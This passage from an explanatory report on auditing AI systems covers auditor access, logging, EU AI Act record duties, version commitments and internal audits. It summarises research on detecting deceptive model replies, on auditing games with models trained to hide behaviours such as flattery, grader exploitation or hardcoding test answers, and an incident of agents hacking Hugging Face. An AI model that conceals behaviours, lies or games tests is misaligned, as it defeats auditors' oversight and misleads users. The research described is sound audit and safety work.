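Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret from the company they are auditing. A company that sees the questions can train its model on them, and it can see every query an auditor sends through its own interface. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. AI developers usually don't need to detect a test in this way, because they already know when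 one is taking place.

### Access, data and computing power compared

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much each resource helps. They simulated auditors with a "probe", a small neural network that takes in whatever the auditor may see and gives a verdict. They varied three things:

- access, from the model's answer alone, through its output probabilities, to its hidden layers one by one, starting with the layer nearest the output
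- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts
- computing power, which they measured by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe

For each combination, they trained the probe on cases where they knew the truth and then scored it on new cases, repeating this 64 times to allow for chance.

P(ℓ, n, p) is the best score a probe reaches with access ℓ, n queries and p parameters. A level curve joins all the combinations with the same P. If one curve passes through both "answers only, 100 queries" and "all layers, 10 queries", a company that won't open its model could offer ten times as many queries instead, and the audit would be just as good. If the curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access makes no difference.

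In one task the auditor estimated a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. For the résumé tool this would be 0.30 minus 0.21, or 0.09. Going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This small effect makes sense because the gap is calculated entirely from the model's outputs. The experiment did not cover the separate task of explaining the gap.

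**Manipulated answers.** In this test, a dishonest developer sometimes replied to a query with the model's answer to a different input. The substitute gave the opposite decision from the true answer with about the same confidence, so it looked plausible. The researchers scored detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

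With the model's yes-or-no predictions alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries the auditor made. On average, the raw output score added 0.08, and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, nearest the input, added 0.05. These gains raised the AUROC to only about 0.69, so a typical probe was still far from reliable with full access. The simulated developer also carelessly handed over the genuine activations for the substituted input. A developer that falsifies answers might falsify activations too. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder, but they did not simulate it.

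**Lies by language models.** The last task used four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. In some conversations the model had instructions to deceive, and the probe had to tell lies from honest replies. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' hidden layers, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, it reached 0.92 from 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. Each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

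The scores behind these averages vary widely between models. The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model when it used only the text of the reply. A rule that set the required access based on tests of one model would be wrong for the other.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In some of the new lies, a model picked a different answer from the one it would normally give, and on two of the models the probes detected these lies no better than chance. Extra training data sometimes made the results worse. The probes may have partly learned to detect that a model had been told to lie, which doesn't help when it lies for another reason. Auditors seldom know beforehand what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is probably closer to what they could expect in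 practice.

The exact figures deserve little weight. The first two tasks used small classifiers with five input features, trained on synthetic data, and the third used one benchmark. The level curves plot the best of 64 runs on the test cases, so they overstate how well a single auditor's probe would perform. Real auditors also lack thousands of cases already labelled as honest or false. The contrast between the first two tasks is more reliable, because each result has a simple explanation that would also apply to larger models.

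### Searching for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a concealed flaw, then ask teams to find out what it is. The teams don't know what to look for, unlike Goyal and colleagues, who knew what their probes were meant to detect. In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams discovered this. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries through an API failed.

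The failure of the one team without internal access is the most direct evidence that queries are insufficient, but it is weak evidence because that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The result also doesn't show whether access to the weights or to the training data made the difference.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

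The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat. The best tool, which did not use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It had a second AI write varied openings of text, which the target model continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations helped on the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. The agent did slightly worse with these tools on models trained more thoroughly in concealment.

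One reason is that the agent used the evidence badly. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A white-box tool pointed to features related to the problems' input and output formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have followed the clue. The researchers had also planted the behaviours deliberately, and flaws that arise in normal training may be harder to find. Still, the results suggest that an audit doesn't automatically improve as the auditor sees more. They also show that "queries only" can mean very different levels of access, since an ordinary chat window doesn't let a tester make a model continue raw text.

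### Internal evidence in audit reports

An auditor also has to report her findings in a form that others can check. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested whether evidence from inside a model improves such reports. A small language model, acting as auditor, wrote ten reports on each of 60 passages from AI laws and policies, each time using a different package of evidence. Some packages contained notes on the text, some contained readings from the internals of a second model that had processed the passage, and some contained both. Reviewers scored 240 of the 600 reports from 1 to 5.

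Reports that used only internal evidence were almost as correct as those that used notes on the text (4.60 against 4.68), but their claims were less well supported by the passage (3.25 against 4.52). The auditor model also misused internal evidence more (an average misuse score of 2.50 against 1.00). Combining the two kinds of evidence made reports slightly more useful (4.92 against 4.68), but the misuse score was still 2.13. The combined packages were about seven times as large as the notes alone, so the gain may come from having more material.

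Yoo also gave the auditor model internal evidence from the wrong case, without telling it. The model cited this evidence nearly as often as genuine evidence. In 39 of the 60 reports, the conclusions were largely correct but the citations were badly wrong, and only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. Someone who checked only whether the conclusions sounded right would have missed the bad citations.

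The test put internal evidence at a disadvantage, because every question could be answered from the passage alone. It also involved no human auditors, and the AI auditor was a small model, with 7 billion parameters. But an audit firm that uses AI to draft reports could easily copy the control by occasionally giving the AI anonymised evidence from another client's system and checking whether the draft changes.

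### Ways to share secrets safely

Several arrangements let auditors work with confidential material without taking it away. The simplest is a room on the company's premises where they can read documents or test the model. Nuclear inspectors have long worked on site, and Charnock and colleagues list the usual precautions, including escorts and background checks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues point out that the researchers could not query the main model involved, so working on site did not give them deep access.

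A restricted sub-team, or "clean team", is a small group within the auditing team that sees the most sensitive material under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The rest of the team receives only its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from company mergers, where rivals need to examine each other's books before they know whether the deal will go through. It requires no new technology, but most of the audit team must sign off on findings based on evidence it hasn't seen.

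Secure remote computation keeps the material on a protected server and sends the auditor's code to it. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a 2023 trial with the video platform Dailymotion, which used software from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. Dailymotion uploaded its recommendation data to a secure server and gave the researchers invented data in the same format.
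2. The researchers wrote their analysis on the invented data and submitted the code with an explanation.
3. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the code to run on the real data.
4. The researchers received the result, which was that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos, without seeing the data.

The arrangement avoided a long legal review, but Dailymotion could have refused any question it disliked.

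In a later trial designed to protect both sides, Anthropic supplied a model and the UK's AI Safety Institute supplied biology questions. Both went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The enclave issued certificates showing that it had run only the code both parties had approved. Anthropic saw that code but not the questions. After setup, the test took less than two hours. However, the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had made public in 2019, and the questions were already public too.

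Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse access. The trials support this conclusion for questions about stored data, such as Dailymotion's, but not yet for the largest models, and Beers and Toner expect that scaling up will take significant engineering work. It could also be expensive. In *Attestable Audits*, Beresford (2025) built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves and found that tests cost 2.2 times as much as on ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as on the graphics chips that usually run AI models.

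Bucknall and colleagues suggest using a vetted intermediary, a neutral body that watches the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. It could confirm to the company that the auditor stayed within the agreed limits, and to the auditor that nobody recorded her questions. This requires no technical advance, but it is still a proposal, and companies would have to give up some control.

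For most audits, people cost more than hardware. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit of a leading AI company costs $300,000 to $600,000, one that relies mainly on direct evidence costs $1 million or more, and one with continuous access costs several million dollars a year. The company's engineers have to set up accounts that expire automatically and give access only to the files the auditor needs, log which ones the auditor opens, and prepare a version of the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to handle the auditor's requests.

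The version labels that outside testers need are also useful to auditors, and an arbitrary label reveals nothing about how the model works. But to be sure she tested the version customers use, an auditor also needs either records that the company can't quietly change or a cryptographic proof.

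## Documentation, logs and proof of which system ran

To check a past decision, an auditor has to know what the system was, what it did that day and which version did it. Companies usually keep these facts in separate places. Product staff write the descriptions, the software writes the logs, and engineers assign a version number to each release. The records are useful only in combination, because a logged score of 52 means little if nobody knows which model produced it.

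### What each record should contain

Several kinds of document describe a system. A datasheet covers a dataset, including who collected it, how, and which people are in it. A model card covers a trained model's intended uses, its test results for different groups and its known limits. Researchers proposed both formats in 2018. A system card also covers the filters, instructions and human checks around the model, and AI developers often publish one with a major release. A technical file is a longer set of documents that a company prepares for regulators.

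An audit log is a time-stamped record of what the system did, the input it acted on and the version that ran. A version identifier labels one exact combination of model, software and settings. A change history lists the differences between one version and the next.

| Record | Fields an auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Description of the system | Intended purpose; origin, labelling and cleaning of the training data; what the system optimises for; test results by group, with the test data, date and signature; known limits; the version described |
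| Audit log | Entry number and time; version identifier; input as the model received it; output; cut-off and other settings; who acted on the output, what they did and why; errors and alerts |
| Version record | Identifier of the model file; versions of the surrounding software, instructions and filters; settings; dates in use and for which customers; what changed, who approved it and which tests they reran |

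The description fields come mainly from the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the EU's list of contents for a technical file. Many of the log fields come from a guide by AESIA, Spain's AI regulator. AESIA's list is longer and includes items such as processor use and encryption, but the agency advises companies to start from the risks they have identified and decide which events they need evidence of.

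### One rejection, six months later

Suppose the résumé tool rejected an applicant on 12 March, and on 15 September she asks the employer why. The vendor's engineer has to recover five things:

1. The version. He looks up the application number in the log and finds the version identifier, which leads him to the archived model, the text-extraction software and the settings of that day.
2. The input. He needs the text that the model received as well as the PDF that the applicant sent. If the software scrambled a two-column résumé, the extracted text will show it.
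3. The score. The log gives 52. He runs the stored text through the archived model to see whether he gets 52 again. If he gets 61, some part of the record is wrong or incomplete.
4. The cut-off. It was 55 in March, so the applicant fell short. The employer lowered it to 50 in June, and anyone who tried her résumé on today's settings could wrongly conclude that she had passed.
5. The human action. A recruiter may have confirmed the rejection, overruled the tool or never opened the application.

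Logs often lack a record of human review. The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. AESIA's example log for a tool that helps decide promotions includes the final decision and the reasons for it. Such a record could show a rejected applicant whether a person reviewed her case, as the employer may have promised in its impact assessment.

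These five facts show what happened but only partly why. The engineer can learn more by editing the stored résumé and rerunning the archived model. If removing an eleven-month career break raises the score from 52 to 58, the break was enough to cause the rejection. Other single changes might also have raised her score past the cutoff, so he should try several before telling her that the break was the only reason.

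He can't do any of this if the tool relied on another company's language model and that company has since retired it. The log is then the only evidence left, and nobody can check it by running the system again.

Storage is rarely a problem. If an entry with the résumé's text takes 10 kilobytes, a million applications take 10 gigabytes. Keeping every version of a 500-megabyte ranking model that the vendor retrains weekly adds 26 gigabytes a year. Privacy is a harder problem, because the logs hold the personal data of applicants who weren't hired. Engineers can keep the résumé texts in a restricted store with a deletion date and put only references to them in the main log.

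### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act treats most tools that rank job applicants as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the act, contains the main duties on records:

- Article 11: the provider, usually the developer, draws up the technical file before the system goes on sale and keeps it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.
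- Article 12: the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life.
- Article 13: deployers receive instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.
- Article 18: the provider keeps the technical file for 10 years after the system goes on sale.
- Article 19: the provider keeps the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and normally for at least six months. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty.

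A vendor that kept logs for only the minimum six months would have deleted the applicant's 12 March entry on 12 September, three days before she asked. A regulator could argue that six months is too short for a hiring tool, since the period must suit the tool's purpose, but the act gives no figure for hiring. The provider and the deployer also have to agree who controls the logs, or each may assume the other is keeping them.

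The act is also vague about what logs must contain. It sets minimum log fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Other systems must record events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system in use. A vendor could leave out the cut-off or the recruiter's action and still argue that it complies.

Technical standards should eventually fill this gap. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by a German technical association, describes a draft standard under which systems log routine activity, automated checks and human interventions, in no prescribed format. The international logging standard had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). By October, the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline listed only one published European standard for high-risk systems, on quality management,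 with the rest still in development.

These delays are one reason the EU postponed the duties, which were due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation of July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, many existing systems will be exempt. A vendor that lawfully sold a tool before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives vendors a reason to postpone improvements or describe them as minor. A regulator who suspects this will need the change history to find out when the exemption ended, and the vendor will need it to show that the exemption still applies.

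### How informative the documents are

Vendors tend to explain what a system is for, but often leave out what data it was trained on and how well it works. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions that US state and local governments ask AI vendors to answer. They used an existing rubric to score 39 completed forms from 1 to 3, and interviewed 19 vendors and public officials.

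Sixteen of the 39 forms earned the top score on intended use and its limits, but 22 earned the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Vendors who gave numbers seldom described the test data, and none had used a public dataset that buyers could try themselves.

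The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition of governments behind the form publishes many completed forms in a searchable registry, and vendors saw this as a chance to advertise. One vendor measured performance as a 70 to 90% cut in the time staff spent writing reports. Vendors also worried about legal risk and about competitors reading their answers. Some officials still found the forms useful as a list of things to ask about. If a vendor writes that it controls bias through "mandatory human review", an official can ask who reviews what and how often they overrule the system.

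The vendors in this sample had chosen to take part in a responsible AI scheme, or at least wanted to sell to its members, so other vendors may well disclose less.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of the biggest AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their products. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effect. They published many test results, but none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorized answers.

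The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Part of the fall since 2024 may reflect changes to the index, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also compiled the information on six of the 13 companies themselves, whereas in 2024 every scored company had submitted its own report. Most of the companies scored in both years lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Some of the decline is certainly real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

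### When two records of the same events disagree

A complete form can still be false, and neither study tested for this. Social media platforms have published reports on their own conduct since Google's first in 2010, but according to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), outsiders could not authenticate the voluntary ones. The Digital Services Act created a partial check by making platforms report twice. They send a record of each moderation decision, such as removing a post, to a public database, and they publish summary reports, which have had to follow a common template since July 2025.

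*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two for eight platforms in the second half of 2025, using all 630 million database records. The table gives the paper's counts of actions that platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their terms. The two columns should match.

| Platform | Database (millions) | Platform's own report (millions) |
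|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

The records are also inconsistent about whether people or software made the decisions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled none of their database records as fully automated. X labelled almost all of its records as free of automation, although it made practically all of the decisions on the day the content appeared. X's median delay in submitting records was 30.9 days and TikTok's was 17.6 days, although the law requires platforms to submit them "without undue delay".

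Trujillo and colleagues graded each platform from 1 to 5 on timeliness, consistency, completeness and formatting. X scored 1.00 for its database records and 4.67 for its report, so a reader who saw only the report would have ranked X among the best platforms. The grades are the researchers' judgements, but the mismatched counts don't depend on them.

A mismatch gives an auditor a specific question to ask. Either figure could be wrong, or the two may count different things. Engineers can avoid most mismatches by calculating the published totals from the same log that supplies the individual records.

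Some reported figures are puzzling even without a second record to check them against. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of user content was 99% accurate but had a recall of 0.15%, meaning that it caught only 0.15% of rule-breaking items. Both figures could be correct, because most videos and comments break no rules, and a filter that misses nearly all violations can still be right 99% of the time. The 0.15% may also be a reporting error, since the corresponding figure for ads was above 99.9%.

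### Comparing two endpoints

Good records of one version don't prove that customers get it. A company can show auditors one system and give customers another, as the dishonest developer did in the simulation by Goyal and colleagues. More often, the versions differ because an engineer deployed the wrong file or a hosting company altered the model to save money.

If a tool always gives the same résumé the same score, the auditor can simply keep 500 test résumés and their scores, submit the résumés to the live product through an ordinary customer account, and compare the new scores with the old ones. But if a change affects only one résumé in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that all 500 scores will match (0.999 to the power of 500).

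Language models vary their replies, so the auditor has to compare collections of replies. She sends the same prompts many times to the endpoint she audited and to the one customers use. She then needs a measure of similarity between two replies, such as the share of positions at which they have the same character, and calculates

D = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

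where A and B are the replies from the two endpoints. If both run the same model, D is close to zero. If the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, D is 0.12. To see whether chance could explain this, she mixes all the replies, deals them into two random piles and recalculates D, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the random splits give 0.12 or more, she concludes that the endpoints differ.

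Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested this method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With an average of 10 replies per prompt, it had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as compressing the model or training it further. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave replies measurably different from those of Meta's published weights.

The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, and different hardware or settings can also produce small differences. It also needs a trusted reference copy. Anyone can download Llama, but for a closed model the auditor depends on the company to supply one. Like the 500 résumés, the test can miss a change that affects only rare prompts.

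### Committing to a version in public

A company can make it much harder to swap models by publishing a cryptographic commitment. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single number in the model changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. The procedure has three steps:

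1. Before the audit, the company publishes the fingerprint of the model, the surrounding software and the settings.
2. The auditor calculates the fingerprint of the files she receives and checks that it matches.
3. Her report names the fingerprint, so readers know exactly which version she tested.

An ordinary server can hash roughly a gigabyte a second, so fingerprinting a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes two or three minutes. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the model, but it can reveal a simple setting. If the cut-off is a whole number from 0 to 100, anyone can calculate all 101 fingerprints and see which one matches. Engineers prevent this by adding a long random number to the setting before hashing it and disclosing that number only to the auditor.

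The same technique protects logs. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before, so altering an entry changes every fingerprint after it. If the vendor sends the latest fingerprint to its customers every night, they can detect later changes to the log, but not entries that were false when first written.

A commitment also doesn't show that the live product uses the committed file. A secure enclave can certify which file it loaded, but it causes the slowdown that Beresford measured and requires outsiders to trust the chip's maker.

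### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It can show that the model with a published fingerprint produced a given output from a given input, without revealing the model's weights.

The company's software first rewrites the model's calculations as a very large set of equations. Most proof systems work with whole numbers, so the software has to round the weights, which can slightly change the results. It then runs the model and commits to all the intermediate values. Checking every equation would be slow, so the proof combines them into a few tests at random points. A correct calculation passes every test, and the chance that an incorrect one does is negligible. The auditor runs these tests on the proof without seeing the intermediate values.

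In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their software took just under 15 minutes on a graphics chip to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. The same pass takes about a second without a proof. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and took a few seconds to check.

Newer software is faster, but leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and many have hundreds of billions. At the 2024 speed, proving a single pass through a model 50 times larger would take about 12 hours, if the computer had enough memory. Proofs are much more practical for small scoring models. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues even proved that they had trained simple recommendation and image models on the data they had committed to.

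An auditor can ask for proofs of a random sample of decisions instead of all of them. If the vendor uses a different model for 1% of applicants, a sample of 300 logged decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one made by that model. At 15 minutes each, the proofs take 75 hours of computing. The vendor must commit to the log before the auditor picks the sample. The auditor also has to compare some entries with what applicants or employers received, because the vendor could log decisions it never made. Even a perfect set of proofs shows only which model ran, and that model could still be unfair.

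### When a finding expires

A proof tied to a fingerprint, like any audit finding, no longer applies to the product once a new version replaces the old one. Even a small change can make the finding out of date. Suppose men's scores on the résumé tool average 50 and women's 47, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. With a cut-off of 45, 69% of the men and 58% of the women pass, an impact ratio of 0.84. If the employer raises the cut-off to 55 without changing the model, the rates fall to 31% and 21% and the ratio to 0.69, so the tool now fails the four-fifths rule.

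Brundage and colleagues recommend that every finding come with the conditions under which it holds, and that it lapse automatically when they no longer do. They would review slow-moving matters such as a company's governance at intervals, examine major changes as they happen, and monitor fast-changing parts automatically. For the résumé tool, this could mean:

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
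| The vendor retrains the model, or a supplier updates one it relies on | All tests of the model's behaviour |
| Someone changes the cut-off, a filter or the model's instructions | Selection rates and impact ratios |
| Engineers replace the text-extraction software | Scores of the stored test résumés |
| The employer starts hiring in a new country or for a new kind of job | Selection rates on recent applicants |
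| A serious error comes to light | The part involved, and whether the logs captured the error |
| A year passes without any of these | Who may change settings, and how staff handle complaints |

A change in who applies is the easiest of these to miss, because no version number changes. Engineers can catch it by tracking selection rates.

A full audit after every weekly retraining would be impractical. The AI Act allows for this by letting providers describe in the technical file the changes they plan and how they will keep the system compliant. For example, a vendor could specify weekly retraining on new applications, with fixed tests and limits that each new model must meet. The auditor would then examine the retraining procedure once and check the test results from time to time.

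Engineers can automate an audit's expiry. Before each release, the deployment software compares the fingerprints of the new files and settings with those in the latest audit report. If any differ, the software marks the audit as out of date wherever the company displays it, and lists the tests to rerun. This works only if the report identifies the release it covers, so it would fail for a hiring audit published without a version number.

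## Internal audits and the work they give engineers

The company's own auditors are often best placed to use these records, because they can inspect the model, question its builders and ask for changes before any customer sees the product. Engineers test whether a product works as designed, while in an internal audit a separate team checks whether it meets criteria fixed beforehand, such as legal duties or the company's published AI principles. A bad result can delay the launch. Birhane and colleagues count an in-house check as an audit only if the auditors, or at least the audit process, are adequately separate from the engineering.

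*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an internal audit in five stages. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. A product can pass every engineering test and still fail the audit, and the paper compares this to a power plant that runs reliably while it pollutes its surroundings.

### Five stages, applied to a photo booth

In one of the paper's two examples, an invented company wants its photo booths to take the picture when the customer smiles. A consultancy builds the smile detector and audits it against its own five principles, which include fairness, safety and privacy.

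1. Scoping. The product team hands over the product requirements and a statement of the principles. The auditors hardly touch the system yet. They ask what it is for, whom it could harm and how similar products have turned out, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. At this point the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed customer.
2. Mapping. The auditors list who worked on the detector and what each person contributed, interview them, and read the files on earlier versions. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a table from safety engineering that lists what could go wrong and with what consequences. One entry is that the booth may exclude autistic people, or people from cultures where a smile in a photograph is less usual.
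3. Collecting artefacts. The auditors work through a checklist of documents that should exist. The product team supplies a model card for the detector and a datasheet for its training photographs, which shows that only about 22% of the faces belong to people over 46. If a document is missing, the auditors can make the team write it or write it themselves.
4. Testing. The auditors try to make the detector fail, starting with the biggest risks in the table. They file the test results and a chart that rates each risk by likelihood and severity. The chart flags privacy, because faces are biometric data, and fairness, because the detector works less well for some groups.
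5. Reflection. The auditors compare the results with the principles and agree a mitigation plan with the engineers. The team might retrain the detector on more varied faces, leave the smile trigger off until a customer turns it on, and tell customers how the booth stores their pictures. All the documents go into a design history file, an idea from the medical-device industry, and the auditors write a summary report from it.

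The consultancy could approve the booth once those changes were made. The paper's other invented client wants a tool that predicts child abuse, where a false alarm may separate a family and a missed case may end in a child's death. Raji and colleagues think an audit might stall or cancel that project. But they describe the audit as informing the decision and don't give the auditors a veto, so a company that adopts the procedure has to decide who can stop a launch.

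It also has to set a pass mark, deciding, for example, whether the detector passes if it recognises 95% of young people's smiles and 88% of older people's. Raji and colleagues raise this question but leave it open. Engineers need a number before the tests start, or they will be tempted to accept whatever result they get. Both clients are invented, so the examples explain how the procedure would run but are not evidence that it works.

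### Faults that appear when the parts are joined

Suppose the résumé vendor has text-extraction software that copies dates correctly and a model that calculates career breaks correctly from clean test files. An update then makes the extraction software write dates with the day first. An applicant left her last job on 3 November 2024, which the software records as 03/11/2024 and the model reads as 11 March. The model therefore overstates her career break by almost eight months, even though both components still pass their own tests.

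Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on auditing such connections and found three places where faults of this kind arise. The hospital examples below are theirs.

| What is joined | In a hospital | In hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of one system | Does sending patient records to a diagnostic model introduce formatting errors? | Does the model receive dates in the format it expects? |
| A system and the people who use it | How do doctors use the tool's advice when deciding whom to treat first? | Do recruiters ever open an application with a low score? |
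| Two or more AI systems | How do a language model's summaries of patient records affect a second model's risk predictions? | Does a model that summarises résumés drop facts that the scoring model needs? |

Even audits that set out to cover the whole system mostly assessed technical performance, usually that of the model. Of the 58 documents, 69% did this, while only 10% assessed whether the connected parts were compatible and 7% whether it was clear who had authority over decisions. One study claimed to audit systems for diagnosing skin cancer but reported only the model's accuracy figures. About two-thirds of the documents proposed a method without applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard.

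Nearly three-quarters of the studies Davis and colleagues reviewed used internal auditing, largely because developers had the necessary access. In many cases, they conclude, "the auditor effectively becomes the auditee". Their searches ended in November 2024 and relied mainly on academic databases, so they may have missed better work that companies keep private.

Connections between companies are the hardest to audit, and only a quarter of the documents discussed the involvement of outside suppliers. Davis and colleagues mention Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Testing Claude's answers would not have revealed that risk.

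Engineers can catch many of the simpler faults with end-to-end tests. For the résumé tool, they could keep a few hundred résumés with known dates, jobs and qualifications, and run them through the whole chain whenever any part changes. They should check the data at each handover as well as the final score, because two errors can cancel out.

### Tools that measure but don't help with the rest

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 people who build or use them. They found 184 tools for setting standards, such as checklists and statements of principle, and 116 for measuring performance. Only 43 helped auditors discover harms, 13 helped people campaign for a remedy or resist a harmful system, and two helped communicate audit results. The catalogue ends in September 2023.

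A standard software package can calculate the résumé tool's impact ratio of 0.70 in seconds, but it won't show that career breaks may be the cause or help the women the tool has already rejected. Someone has to talk to applicants, trace the affected cases and reopen them.

More recent research suggests that the imbalance persists. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. Before about 2022, many of these people had never tested a system for fairness, and some who found bias did so "by happenstance". Since 2023, studies have described regular fairness tests, dedicated jobs and internal audits. But the tools still focus on models' outputs and offer little help with earlier choices, such as how to label the data.

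### Time, authority and the fear of a paper trail

More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give this work a lower priority than building products. The teams doing it are short of staff and have to fit their checks into the product team's schedule, which often leaves time for only a superficial test. Managers push back when a check would cost money or delay a launch, which is when an audit needs authority. These problems are worse at start-ups. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a study of a workshop at one start-up, seven of eight participants agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. Most of what the company knew about AI governance had been known only to one officer or kept in documents that others seldom used.

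The count of 120 measures how often researchers reported the problem, not how many companies have it. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. Still, the complaint has hardly changed since 2019, even as companies have hired more people for the work.

More staff and better forms may not be enough if engineers don't see the point. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed about 22 hours of meetings at a technology organisation whose active governance team coached data scientists and gave them detailed templates. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation. One team filled in its templates afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. Another person, when asked about possible harms, immediately replied that the project had none.

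The researchers then tried giving people short, surprising stories about harm from their own kind of system. In one, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, and eventually traps a disabled employee for hours. In a test with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long looking for harms as those who read ordinary ones, and identified five times as many new categories of harm. This is an easy way to improve the scoping stage, but the study measured only immediate reactions, so whether anyone built a safer product is unknown.

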